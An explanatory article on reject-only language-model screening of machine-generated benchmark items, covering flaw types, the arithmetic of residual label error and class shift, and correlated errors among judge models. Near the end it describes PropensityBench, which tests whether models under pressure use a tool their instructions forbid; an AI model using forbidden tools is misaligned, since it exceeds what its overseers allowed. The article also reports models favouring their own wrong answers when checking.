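# Reject-only LLM screening of machine-generated benchmark items: what it removes, what it leaves, and how to audit it

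## What a reject-only screen is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score AI models. Each *item* pairs a text with a *label*, the answer or category that the benchmark treats as correct, and a model earns a point when its answer matches the label. Writing items by hand is slow, so many builders use a program or a language model to generate both the items and their labels. Some of these items are flawed. A common remedy is to have a language model read every finished item and decide whether to keep or reject it. This model is called the *screen*, and it is *reject-only* if it may discard items but may not edit or relabel them.

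How much a reject-only screen improves the labels depends on which flaws it can detect and how often it errs.

### One item from generator to release

Take an invented benchmark that asks whether a parcel came late. A program draws two dates, the promised one and the actual one, and applies a rule: if the parcel arrived after the promised date the label is "late", otherwise "on time". It draws Thursday 12 March and Saturday 14 March, so the label is "late". Only then does a language model come in, with the instruction to write a customer's message that mentions both dates and avoids the word "late":

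> My order was due on Thursday 12 March and reached me on Saturday the 14th. The box was fine, thanks.

The program and the model together make up the *generator*. The item's label is a *label by construction*, meaning the rule or instruction behind the item sets it before the text is written, and no reader assigns it later.

Real benchmark builders work in much the same way. In *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), templates for support tickets declare certain facts, such as whether money is at stake, and code derives each ticket's priority from those facts by a stated policy. The pipeline in *Maya a1* (2026) skips the facts and prompts the language model Qwen3.8-27B for ten realistic inputs whose correct answer is a given label, so the label is right only if the model followed the prompt.

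Before any model judges the parcel item, a *structural validator*, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, checks the item. It confirms that the label is one of the two permitted words, that both dates occur in the text, that the word "late" does not, and that the rule gives the same label when the code runs it again. These checks are exact and take little compute, but they do not test what the text means. A message saying that the order was due on the 14th and came on the 12th also contains both dates, so it passes with the label "late" even though the order came early. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) gave each of their 50 problem generators a similar validation routine, which checks, for instance, that prompts are not empty and that the stored answer earns full credit. They warn that these checks do not establish that a problem is semantically correct.

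The item then goes to the screen, which returns "keep". The builder publishes it with the label that the program computed at the start. If the screen had returned "reject", the builder would have removed the item from the release and left every other item unchanged.

### Four kinds of flaw

The model might have written that the order "reached me on Saturday the 14th and I am still waiting for it". A careful reader can see that this is incoherent without looking at the label.

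Or the model might have swapped the dates, so that the message makes sense but the label "late" is wrong. A reader can catch this only by working out the answer and comparing it with the label. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) checked stories meant to have the incentives of a particular game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether the text was coherent and, separately, whether the incentives matched the intended game. Many of the stories that crowdworkers wrote for the prisoner's dilemma described some other game. Language models make this kind of error too. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write sentence pairs in imitation of examples, and kept equal numbers for each of three intended labels. Human annotators labeled only 15 percent of the pairs as contradictions, though a third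 were meant to be.

An ambiguous item has two defensible labels. Suppose the courier left a card on Thursday evening and the customer collected the parcel on Saturday. Whether the parcel came late depends on whether a failed attempt counts as delivery. In one WANLI pair, the premise is that violent crime has dropped by "almost half", and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One annotator thought the hypothesis followed from the premise, and another thought it contradicted the premise. A single reader can easily miss the ambiguity, because someone who settles on one reading and finds that it agrees with the label has no reason to look for another.

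The fault can also lie in the labelling rule. If the programmer typed "on or after" instead of "after", every parcel that arrives on the promised day is labelled "late". Published collections contain errors like this. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 14 faulty sentence templates among the 214 behind StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, and every story that uses one of them has the same fault. Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in two other collections of program-made problems, in 13 of the 105 tasks of Reasoning Gym and in nine generators of SynLogic. One Reasoning Gym task labels some invalid syllogisms as valid. Another reverses certain family relations, giving "mother-in-law" where the answer should be "daughter-in-law". In one SynLogic number puzzle, the program picks the inequality signs at random without checking the stored solution,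 so with the default four signs only about one solution in sixteen fits its own puzzle.

A reader who sees one item at a time can often notice individual errors caused by a bad rule, but cannot tell that they share a cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a case from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, where several containers can share one location and the builder's code recorded only one of them. In 303 test records, the label therefore names a neighbour of the container that the text mentions. Four strong models answered with the container in the text 98 to 99 percent of the time, so the conflict was visible in individual records. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 answer 330 questions about guardrail prompts without seeing the labels, and it disagreed with ten of the labels. All ten were on questions from three templates whose stated rule left the answer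 open, a pattern that appears only when someone sorts the disagreements by template.

Some bad rules cause errors that can't be found by reading items one at a time, because every item looks right. Suppose the parcel benchmark is meant to test whether a customer has a right to a refund, and the carrier's terms, which no item quotes, allow three days' grace. In every item with a delay of three days or less, the message is coherent and "late" is a fair description of it, but "late" is the wrong answer to the question about refunds.

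### Keep, reject and the two mistakes

Call an item good if it is coherent and correctly labelled, and flawed otherwise. Two verdicts on two sorts of item give four outcomes.

| | Screen keeps it | Screen rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | correct keep | false rejection |
| Flawed item | missed defect | correct rejection |

A reject-only screen can reject a usable item (a *false rejection*) or keep a defective one (a *missed defect*), which may cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The *residual label error* is the share of kept items with wrong labels. It depends on both kinds of mistake and on how many wrong labels the generator produced.

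A single figure for how often the screen agrees with human readers can hide how often it keeps flawed items and how often it rejects good ones. If 95 items in 100 are good, a screen that keeps everything agrees with a perfect reader on 95 items but catches none of the five flawed ones. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, reviewed fourteen research reports and found that high overall accuracy often goes together with weak detection of flawed items. Measuring the two mistakes separately requires an *audit*, in which people read a random sample of items. The sample has to include rejected items so that readers can find good ones the screen wrongly rejected.

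### Why the screen may not correct anything

A reject-only screen discards even items whose only fault is a wrong label, because a mistaken rejection does less harm than a mistaken correction. Suppose the screen misclassifies the original parcel message as describing an on-time delivery. A reject-only screen discards the item, and the benchmark is one good item smaller. A screen that can relabel items replaces "late" with "on time", adding a wrong label that looks like every other label in the data. A screen that can repair items might rewrite the message to fit the mistaken reading, with much the same result.

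A reject-only screen cannot change labels, so every wrong label in the release came from the generator. Screening can reduce the number of wrong labels or leave it unchanged, but their share will rise if the screen discards correctly labelled items at a higher rate than mislabelled ones.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) swapped the model behind its difficulty filter, and the stored answers were identical for all 89 questions that survived both versions. They could hardly have differed, since a program computes the answers and neither filter touches them. Limiting a screen to rejecting items ensures that it leaves the labels of the remaining items unchanged. The screen can still change how often each label occurs, for example by rejecting more "late" items than "on time" items. If nobody records that shift, it is a case of *label drift*, an unrecorded change between the generated pool and the released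 set in what the labels say, how often each occurs or what they stand for.

Some builders write the restriction into the prompt. The validator instructions in *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for visual search, read: "Do not infer missing evidence or repair the item during validation." *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) applies the same rule to human checkers. The few items that a majority of them flag are dropped, not corrected or re-annotated.

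Some benchmark builders relabel or repair items instead of only rejecting them, sometimes for good reasons. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand software version constraints, for which a program can compute the right answer. Its builders let language models propose difficult items, discard the proposed answers and use the program to label everything. Liu and colleagues treated GPT-3's pairs as unlabelled and paid people to assign the labels and, where useful, revise the text. ToMi, a set of script-generated stories about what characters believe, had ambiguous wording about where its containers stood; *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) repairs it with a script that adds a clarifying sentence. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) runs a repair loop and rejects only items it cannot fix, such as those with an image too unclear to support the distance judgement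 that the question asks for. In none of these cases does a language model alone overwrite a label. How well language models relabel or repair items is a separate question, and Moore and Diana found the evidence on automated revision mixed.

### Four ways to put the question

A builder can have the screen solve the item without seeing the label, then compare its answer with the label. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the second pass receives the message and the list of options and picks one option, and the row is kept only if that pick equals the intended answer. The screen's answer is then discarded, so the method remains reject-only. *Maya a1* uses the same design and acknowledges that the filter removes hard, valid inputs as well as those that are ambiguous to the model, and that it cannot remove errors the model makes consistently, because the same model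 wrote the items. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* uses a variant in which the verifier also receives the intended evidence. If the verifier still cannot recover the stored answer, the question is ambiguous, the answer is wrong or the evidence is insufficient.

Blind solving can miss contradictions in an item. In the parcel example, the customer says they received the order on Saturday and are still waiting for it. A solver will probably answer "late" anyway, which matches the label, so the screen keeps the item.

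The second format gives the screening model the finished item, including its label, and asks whether the item is correct. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) does something similar with the definitions and proofs from which it later builds questions. Four models judge each one three times, and it is kept if at least eight of the twelve judgments are that it is mathematically correct. *Proof2Hybrid* does not expect this to remove difficult material, because a model that cannot follow a proof will find no flaw in it and pass it. For the same reason, a difficult proof that is wrong has a good chance of passing.

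A screen that sees the label may also accept it without checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a script that turned human feedback into labels and defaulted to "non-violative" whenever a certain string was missing. The script therefore gave that label to a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent under test flagged the omission, the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. That judge was scoring answers, not screening items, but a screen that defers to the label would fail in the same way.

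A checklist breaks the verdict into yes-or-no criteria. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies four criteria to facts that a program has pulled from a knowledge base and put into templates. An item passes only if its wording is natural, each entity has one clear meaning ("bat" fails), the entities are well known, and the facts are true. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web-page requests, has seven criteria. It automatically rejects items that fail at least one of four specific criteria, accepts items that cleanly pass all seven, and sends the rest to human experts. A checklist that includes coherence can catch the nonsense that blind solving lets through, but one with no criterion about the label will pass the message with the swapped dates.

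Finally, the screen can rate items on a scale and set a cut-off. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science code, a model scores each item from 1 to 3 on four dimensions, including the clarity of the task description, and a single 1 disqualifies the item. Builders also combine formats. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) first applies three yes-or-no tests, including whether the given answer is correct, and then has two models score the remaining items out of 12. To pass, an item needs an average of at least 8 and no zero on any dimension. Using a total lets strengths offset weaknesses, and most of the points here are for qualities such as educational significance, while only two are for whether the answer follows from the question.

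### Where the method comes from

The blind format descends from *round-trip consistency*, which Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* to filter training data. One model picks a short answer from a passage, a second writes a question to fit that answer, and a third answers the question from the passage. The filter keeps the passage, question and answer as a triple if the two answers match, and discards them otherwise. Alberti and colleagues checked some triples by hand and found that 39 percent of 46 consistent ones were correct, compared with 16 percent of 44 discarded ones.

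Triples that passed the filter were more than twice as likely to be correct as those that failed, but most that passed were still wrong. In one run the filter kept 2.4 million of 8 million triples. If the hand-checked rates held there, it discarded nearly as many correct triples as it kept. These figures are rough because the samples are small. The filter was good enough for training, since models pretrained on the filtered triples beat models pretrained on unfiltered ones. A benchmark can tolerate far fewer errors, because each wrong label counts against a model that answers correctly.

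Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, soon objected that the filter discards valid questions along with invalid ones. They generated two questions per answer to give each answer a second chance of passing. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, suspected that some high-quality items are hard for the filtering model. They dropped the separate filter and ranked items by the probability that the generator had assigned to them. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, still applied the filtering idea to document search, keeping a machine-written query only if a search model ranked its source passage first.

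Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, applied the generate-and-filter approach to test items, using language models both to write evaluation sets and to help filter them. A year later, Chan and colleagues tried to automate the quality checks on their cooperation scenarios. Their results with hired checkers gave them reason to try. The checkers had rejected 66 percent of the prisoner's dilemma stories written by a GPT-3 model, and when the researchers reviewed twenty of the checkers' majority verdicts for that game, they disagreed with 85 percent.

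They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on scenarios for the dictator game, in which one party decides how to split something with another. The model judged 60 held-out scenarios with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent for accepting everything. At a setting that kept half of the good scenarios, it accepted 13, none of them flawed. They then had a newer model, text-davinci-003, judge 30 scenarios about punishment using a few worked examples and a checklist, and also judged the scenarios themselves. On one group of four questions, the model passed 27 scenarios, including all four flawed ones, and rejected three good ones. On another group of two questions, it passed 16 scenarios, all good, and rejected all six flawed ones along with eight good ones.

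## The arithmetic of rejection

Three numbers determine the share of wrong labels left in a benchmark after screening: e, the share of labels that were wrong before screening; s, the share of wrongly labelled items the screen rejects; and f, the share of correctly labelled items it rejects. Builders rarely know any of these and have to estimate them with an audit, but the same arithmetic applies whatever their values.

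### How much label error remains

In a pool of N items, eN have wrong labels, and the screen keeps e(1 − s)N of them. The other (1 − e)N have correct labels, and the screen keeps (1 − e)(1 − f)N. Dividing the wrong labels kept by all the items kept cancels N and gives the residual label error e′:

e′ = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a builder generates 10,000 parcel messages, and 8 percent of them have wrong labels. The screen rejects half of the mislabeled messages and a tenth of the correctly labeled ones, so it keeps 400 of the 800 mislabeled messages and 8,280 of the 9,200 correct ones. The release has 8,680 items, and 4.6 percent of its labels are wrong.

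The screen also rejected 1,320 items, of which 920 were good, assuming every correctly labelled message is also coherent. About 70 percent of its rejections were therefore mistakes, even though it is five times as likely to reject a wrong label as a correct one. This happens because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the pool by more than eleven to one. A builder who finds mostly good items among the rejects can conclude that the screen is wasteful, but it may still be cutting the error rate nearly in half. Overall agreement is also misleading, since this screen makes the right decision on 86.8 percent of items, while one that keeps everything does so on 92 percent.

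Dividing wrong labels by correct ones, before and after, gives a simpler form of the same result:

e′ / (1 − e′) = e / (1 − e) × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The screen multiplies the odds of a wrong label by (1 − s)/(1 − f). That factor is below one, and label error falls, only when s is greater than f. Here are three screens applied to the same 10,000 items:

| Screen | s | f | Wrong labels kept | Correct labels kept | Residual error |
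|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the wrong labels | 50% | 10% | 400 | 8,280 | 4.6% |
| Sees incoherence only | 10% | 10% | 720 | 8,280 | 8.0% |
| Rejects correct labels more often | 5% | 20% | 760 | 7,360 | 9.4% |

The second screen detects only incoherent text. A tenth of the messages in the pool are incoherent, and incoherence is unrelated to whether the label is correct. The screen therefore removes a tenth of the wrong labels and a tenth of the correct ones, so the label error rate stays at 8 percent. Removing 1,000 incoherent messages is useful, but it isn't evidence that the labels got better.

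The third case could arise when a screen solves each item without seeing its label, fails on many of the hard ones, and makes the same mistakes as the generator. The screen removes 40 wrong labels and 1,840 correct ones, and the error rate among the remaining items rises to 9.4 percent.

Published error rates for models that check answers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such models, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Those rates would leave the parcel pool with an error rate of 3.4 percent. The review also cites a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Screening at those rates would reduce the pool's error rate to 0.3 percent but discard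 about 3,600 good items. The wrong solutions in the second test were artificially corrupted, which probably made them easier to catch than a generator's natural mistakes.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference e − e′ the *verifier gain*. It equals the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, and is 3.4 percentage points in the first row of the table. They recommend it over the checker's own accuracy, which they found does not reliably predict how much checking improves the results.

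The same arithmetic shows that training data can tolerate much more label error than a benchmark can. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data and under idealised conditions, a classifier trained on screened machine-made labels becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ). Here ψ is the share of wrong labels kept, or 1 − s, and φ is the share of correct labels kept, or 1 − f. At that threshold e′ is one half, so training succeeds in this setting whenever the kept data has more correct labels than wrong ones. With the first screen in the table, the generator could get up to 64 percent of its labels wrong. Benchmarks have no threshold below which label errors stop affecting scores. With a residual error of 4.6 percent, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95.4. To reduce that error to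 1 percent with f still at 10 percent, the screen would have to catch about 90 percent of the wrong labels.

### How the mix of items shifts

A second formula gives the change in how often each label occurs. If p(y) is the share of class y in the generated pool and a(y) is the screen's acceptance rate for that class, then

share of class y among kept items = p(y)a(y) / Σ p(k)a(k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. The shares stay the same only if the screen accepts every class at the same rate.

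Suppose the parcel pool has 5,000 "on time" and 5,000 "late" items, and the screen accepts 90 percent of the first and 70 percent of the second. It keeps 4,500 "on time" and 3,500 "late" items, so the "on time" share rises from 50 to 56 percent without any label being edited. A model that always answers "on time" gains six points of accuracy.

Even a perfect screen can cause such a shift. If a screen rejects every wrong label and no correct one, its acceptance rate for a class is the share of that class that the generator got right. In WANLI, a third of the examples were intended to be contradictions, but annotators found that only 15 percent were. At most 45 percent of the intended contradictions can therefore have been right, so a perfect reject-only screen would have discarded more than half of that class.

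The formula works for any grouping of items, and the groups that lose the largest share of their items may be unlabelled. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for synthetic records such as clinical notes. In its pipeline, a program draws a set of facts, a language model writes them up, and a checker extracts the facts from the text and compares them with the originals. On the first attempt, text by Llama-3.1-70B passed for 82 percent of typical combinations of facts and 18 percent of atypical ones. The model tended to replace unusual combinations with more common ones. If atypical items made up 10 percent of a pool, they would make up only 2.4 percent of the items that passed at these rates. The checker relies mostly on exact extraction, so the difference comes mainly from the writing model's failures and much less from any misjudgement by the checker.

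### Why filling quotas does not undo the shift

When screening leaves a class short of its quota, the usual remedy is to generate more items until the quota is met. This restores the class count but not the original mix of items within the class, because the replacements come from the same generator and go through the same screen.

Suppose that 80 percent of the "late" messages describe a plain delay and 20 percent describe something awkward, such as an order that came in two parts. The screen accepts 80 percent of the plain ones and 30 percent of the awkward ones, which gives the 70 percent acceptance rate for "late" used above. To fill a quota of 5,000, the builder has to generate about 7,140 "late" items. The final 5,000 contain about 430 awkward messages, compared with 1,000 in an unscreened set of the same size. A table of label counts would not reveal this loss, because the labels would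 still be balanced.

A similar loss occurs in training data. *FastMCTS* (2025) sorted mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and compared two ways of collecting correct solutions. Plain rejection sampling, which generates solutions and keeps the correct ones, produced a set of solutions less balanced across the levels than a tree search that put more effort into hard problems.

Replacing rejected items doesn't lower the label error either. Lu and colleagues point out that if a builder keeps resampling until the checker accepts an answer, the accuracy of the final answer approaches that of accepted answers in general. Within one kind of item, any replacement is as likely to be wrong as the first item kept.

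A builder could set a separate quota for awkward messages, or keep the facts of a rejected item and ask for a new text. Cheng and colleagues take the second approach, telling the writing model which facts it got wrong and allowing up to ten attempts, after which 88 percent of the atypical cases pass. They also log the cases that never pass, so that users can see what is missing. This works because their checker is fairly exact. With a weaker screen, insisting on the hard cases can fill the quota mostly with wrong labels. Suppose the generator gets only 18 percent of some kind of item right, and the screen has the values in the first row of the table, with s at 50 percent and f at 10 percent. The formula then gives a residual error of 72 percent.

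### When the screen shares the generator's mistakes

The value of s is an average over different kinds of error, weighted by how often the generator makes each kind. Suppose a version of the parcel benchmark describes delays in words, and the writing model uses "brought forward by two days" to mean "postponed by two days". This mistake produces 600 of the 800 wrong labels, and the other 200 are random slips. A screen that misreads the phrase in the same way rejects only a tenth of the 600, because the labels match its own reading. It rejects 90 percent of the slips, so it catches 240 of the 800 errors in total, and s is 30 percent. With f at 10 percent, the residual error is 6.3 percent. If all 800 errors had been slips, it would have been 1 percent.

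Of the 560 wrong labels that survive, 540 come from the shared confusion. These are worse than 540 random errors would be, because they all mark a tested model correct for misunderstanding "brought forward" and wrong for understanding it.

Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models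 weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A blind-solving screen likewise lets a wrong label through when the solver gives the same wrong answer.

More direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had 37 models check their own and other models' answers on nine sets of problems. Models were more inclined to accept wrong answers from themselves and from their own model family. Across families, they accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. Checking another family's answers gave the largest gains. Checking also helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of factual recall, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

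*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models that read both images and text answer medical questions, then had each model judge the same wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, even after adjusting for lenient judges and for models whose errors were especially plausible. When each model checked its own answers, it accepted 71 percent of the wrong ones on average. That gives an s of 29 percent, so a screen like this would lower label error only if it rejected fewer than 29 percent of the correct labels.

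Hiding the answer didn't help much. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79 percent of cases. This is evidence that blind solving alone does not make a screen independent of the generator. These were small models on medical images, and Jin and colleagues found false acceptance 22 to 34 points lower on general-purpose questions, so the size of the effect will not carry over to every benchmark. They got somewhat better results by asking a fresh copy of the model only about the visual detail that separated the two candidate answers. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12.1 percent of the rightly accepted ones. As a second screen, its s would be modestly greater than its f.

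Using a different or stronger model as the screen doesn't guarantee good screening either. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and tried several ways of choosing which to train on. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but chose among Llama-2's summaries no better than chance, while Llama-2 itself chose better. This is weak evidence about screens, because both models chose the texts they found most predictable, which is a different task from judging whether a label is right. But it does show that a model's skill at producing answers can't replace measuring s and f.

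### Why extra votes add little

If one screen misses half the wrong labels, a builder might add a second and keep only items that both accept. If the two made their mistakes independently, a quarter of the wrong labels would get past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept a false claim at the rate

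p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate at which both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what shared errors add, which can be large. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, two independent models would both be wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims, but if the weaker model also makes all of the better model's errors, both would be wrong on 5 percent.

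Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, a simple classifier that reads a verdict from a model's internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In the parcel example, where each screen misses half of the 800 wrong labels, these correlations would leave 272 wrong labels with a same-family pair and 252 with a mixed pair, compared with 200 if the screens were independent. Replacing the second screen with a more accurate one from the same family, which misses 40 percent instead of 50, would leave about 231. In this example, a more accurate second screen helps more than one from a different family, and their data are consistent with this. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9 percent, but with another type of probe same-family pairs accepted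 fewer, 8.4 percent against 8.9.

Lu and colleagues found that checking across families gave the largest gains. This seems to conflict with Gorbett's result, but the two studies measured different things. In Lu's experiments, one model checks answers that another model wrote, as a screen does with a generator's items. In Gorbett's, the models judge fixed claims that neither of them wrote, which is closer to the relation between two screens. Together, the studies suggest choosing a screen from a different family than the generator, but expecting little from a second screen just because it comes from yet another family.

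Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from a collection with 100 human annotations each, and the majority of those counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

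effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation.

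People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. This disagreement does not explain everything, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed.

A blind-solving screen that required all nine judges to match the label, rather than a majority, would reject 71 percent of such items even if every label were correct, because all nine gave the right answer on only 290 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors were independent. When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although only 16.5 percent of the items were contradictions. A screen built from these judges would therefore tend to pass items wrongly labelled "contradiction" and reject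 correct items from the other two classes, shifting the class balance as described above.

Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them can recover those answers. Some of the 17 may be faults in the answer key rather than shared errors, and the count doesn't separate the two. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2 percent, so even the formulas above are too optimistic for large panels. Question format also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model missed the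 same ten.

A majority vote can even do worse than its best member when the models differ in quality, because weak models can outvote a strong one. In Chen's tests, a majority vote of three models scored on average 10 points below the best of the three on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier mix. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model, 84.3 percent against 90.5. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

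Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Chen found that when the members were about equally good, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best single model by about 2.7 points. Picking the best single judge also requires correct labels to test it on, which a builder who is still screening may not have. A panel of two or three comparable models seems reasonable, but treating a nine-to-nothing vote as near certainty doesn't.

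### What rejection cannot do

Rejection can't correct a label, so even a perfect screen can't increase the number of correct labels. The first screen in the table lowered the error rate from 8 to 4.6 percent, but it also reduced the number of correct labels from 9,200 to 8,280.

Reject-only screening can't add a kind of item that the generator never writes. If no message in the pool mentions a failed delivery attempt, then p(y) for that kind is zero, and so is its share of the release at any acceptance rate. Drawing replacements from the same generator doesn't change this.

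A screen also can't repair a wrong labelling rule. If someone types "on or after" instead of "after" in the parcel rule, every same-day delivery is mislabelled. For those items e is 100 percent, and the formula gives an e′ of 100 percent for any screen that lets at least one through. A perfect screen would remove them all and leave only correct labels, but the benchmark would then contain no same-day deliveries and couldn't detect a model that gets them wrong. If the rule ignores something the items never mention, like the three days' grace in the refund example, the screen will reject wrong and right labels at about the same rate unless they differ in some other way, and the error rate will change little until someone changes the rule.

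## What benchmark builders report about their own screens

Builders rarely publish the three rates used in the formulas above. They do report where the screen sits in the pipeline, often how many items passed, and sometimes what people found when they read a sample. In one recent project, the builders kept every rejected item and checked a sample by hand, which makes it possible to estimate the screen's mistakes.

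### Where the screen sits

*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* screens finished items with four tests, and an item must pass all of them. An item is a question with a stored answer and three groups of documents: some contain the evidence, some are on the topic but useless, and a model wrote the rest to mislead. Verifier models from several families see the question in four contexts. Given only the evidence, they must recover the stored answer. Given no documents, they must fail, because a question they can answer from memory does not test searching. They read each supposedly useless document on its own to check that it doesn't support the answer. They also read the misleading documents without the evidence, and judge whether these are tempting but can be ruled out from the question's wording.

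Only the first test checks whether the answer is right. The second deliberately removes correctly labelled items that are easy to remember, which is a flaw in this benchmark but not a labelling error. The number of rejected items would so overstate the number of wrong labels even if every verdict were correct. The third test is not strictly reject-only, because when a "useless" document turns out to contain evidence, the pipeline sometimes drops just that document instead of the whole item. The label then stays the same, but the material that goes with it changes.

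Three graduate students then read 100 accepted items. They could see the stored answer but not the pipeline's explanations. By majority vote, the documents supported the answer in 97 items, and 94 items were usable in every respect (95 percent interval: 87 to 98 percent). The builders dropped the six flawed items. If the roughly 330 accepted items that the students did not read are flawed at the same rate, about 20 flawed items remain. The students read no rejected items, so the false rejection rate is unknown, as the paper acknowledges.

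The judge in *Cookie-Bench* has the narrower job of deciding only whether an item is admissible. The items are requests for web pages, just over half of them from real users, and they have no answer key. Unsafe content, private information, a page that could not run in an ordinary browser, and contradictory requirements each lead to automatic rejection. Doubts about the other three criteria, such as unclear intent or a need for outside services, go to an expert. Other stages assign the category and difficulty.

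Reviewers with a front-end background also re-examine a sample of the judge's acceptances and rejections and can overrule it, which is how an audit should work. But the published counts don't show how strict the judge was. Removing duplicates reduced the initial 1,000 candidates to 964, yet the finished benchmark again has 1,000 entries. The reasons for rejection are also puzzling, because the most common causes of automatic rejection among real users' requests were dependence on outside services and unclear intent, and the stated rule should have sent both to an expert.

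*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applies its screen earlier in the pipeline. The benchmark measures whether a model under pressure will use a tool that its instructions forbid, so each of its 979 scenarios has to offer a safe tool and a forbidden one that accomplish the same task. A language model writes each scenario in five steps, from an outline of the situation to the messages that apply the pressure. After each step, code tests the structure and a model judges quality, coherence and realism. These early checks can stop a fault in the outline from spreading to later steps.

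One of the coded tests proves whether the agent can use other tools to collect the values that the safe tool needs. A model judge could only estimate this. The code treats the other tools as links in a graph and searches for a route to every value. If any value has no route, the agent could never make a valid call to the safe tool, so its choice would be meaningless.

Human experts then reviewed the whole benchmark, refining some scenarios and removing others. The quality of the final set therefore depends on the coded tests, the model verdicts and the human review together, and cannot be used to measure how well the model judge alone worked.

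### What a pass rate can mean

Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026) used GPT-5 mini in *MS-Exam-Gen* to write multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis from a collection of 66 sources, and had the same model check each question against the source passages. The model saw the question, answer key and explanation, and judged whether the passages answered the question, whether they supported the key and whether only one option was right. It accepted 1,935 of the 1,950 questions in the first batch. Basit and colleagues call this a consistency screen and "not evidence of clinical correctness", because the same model wrote and judged the questions.

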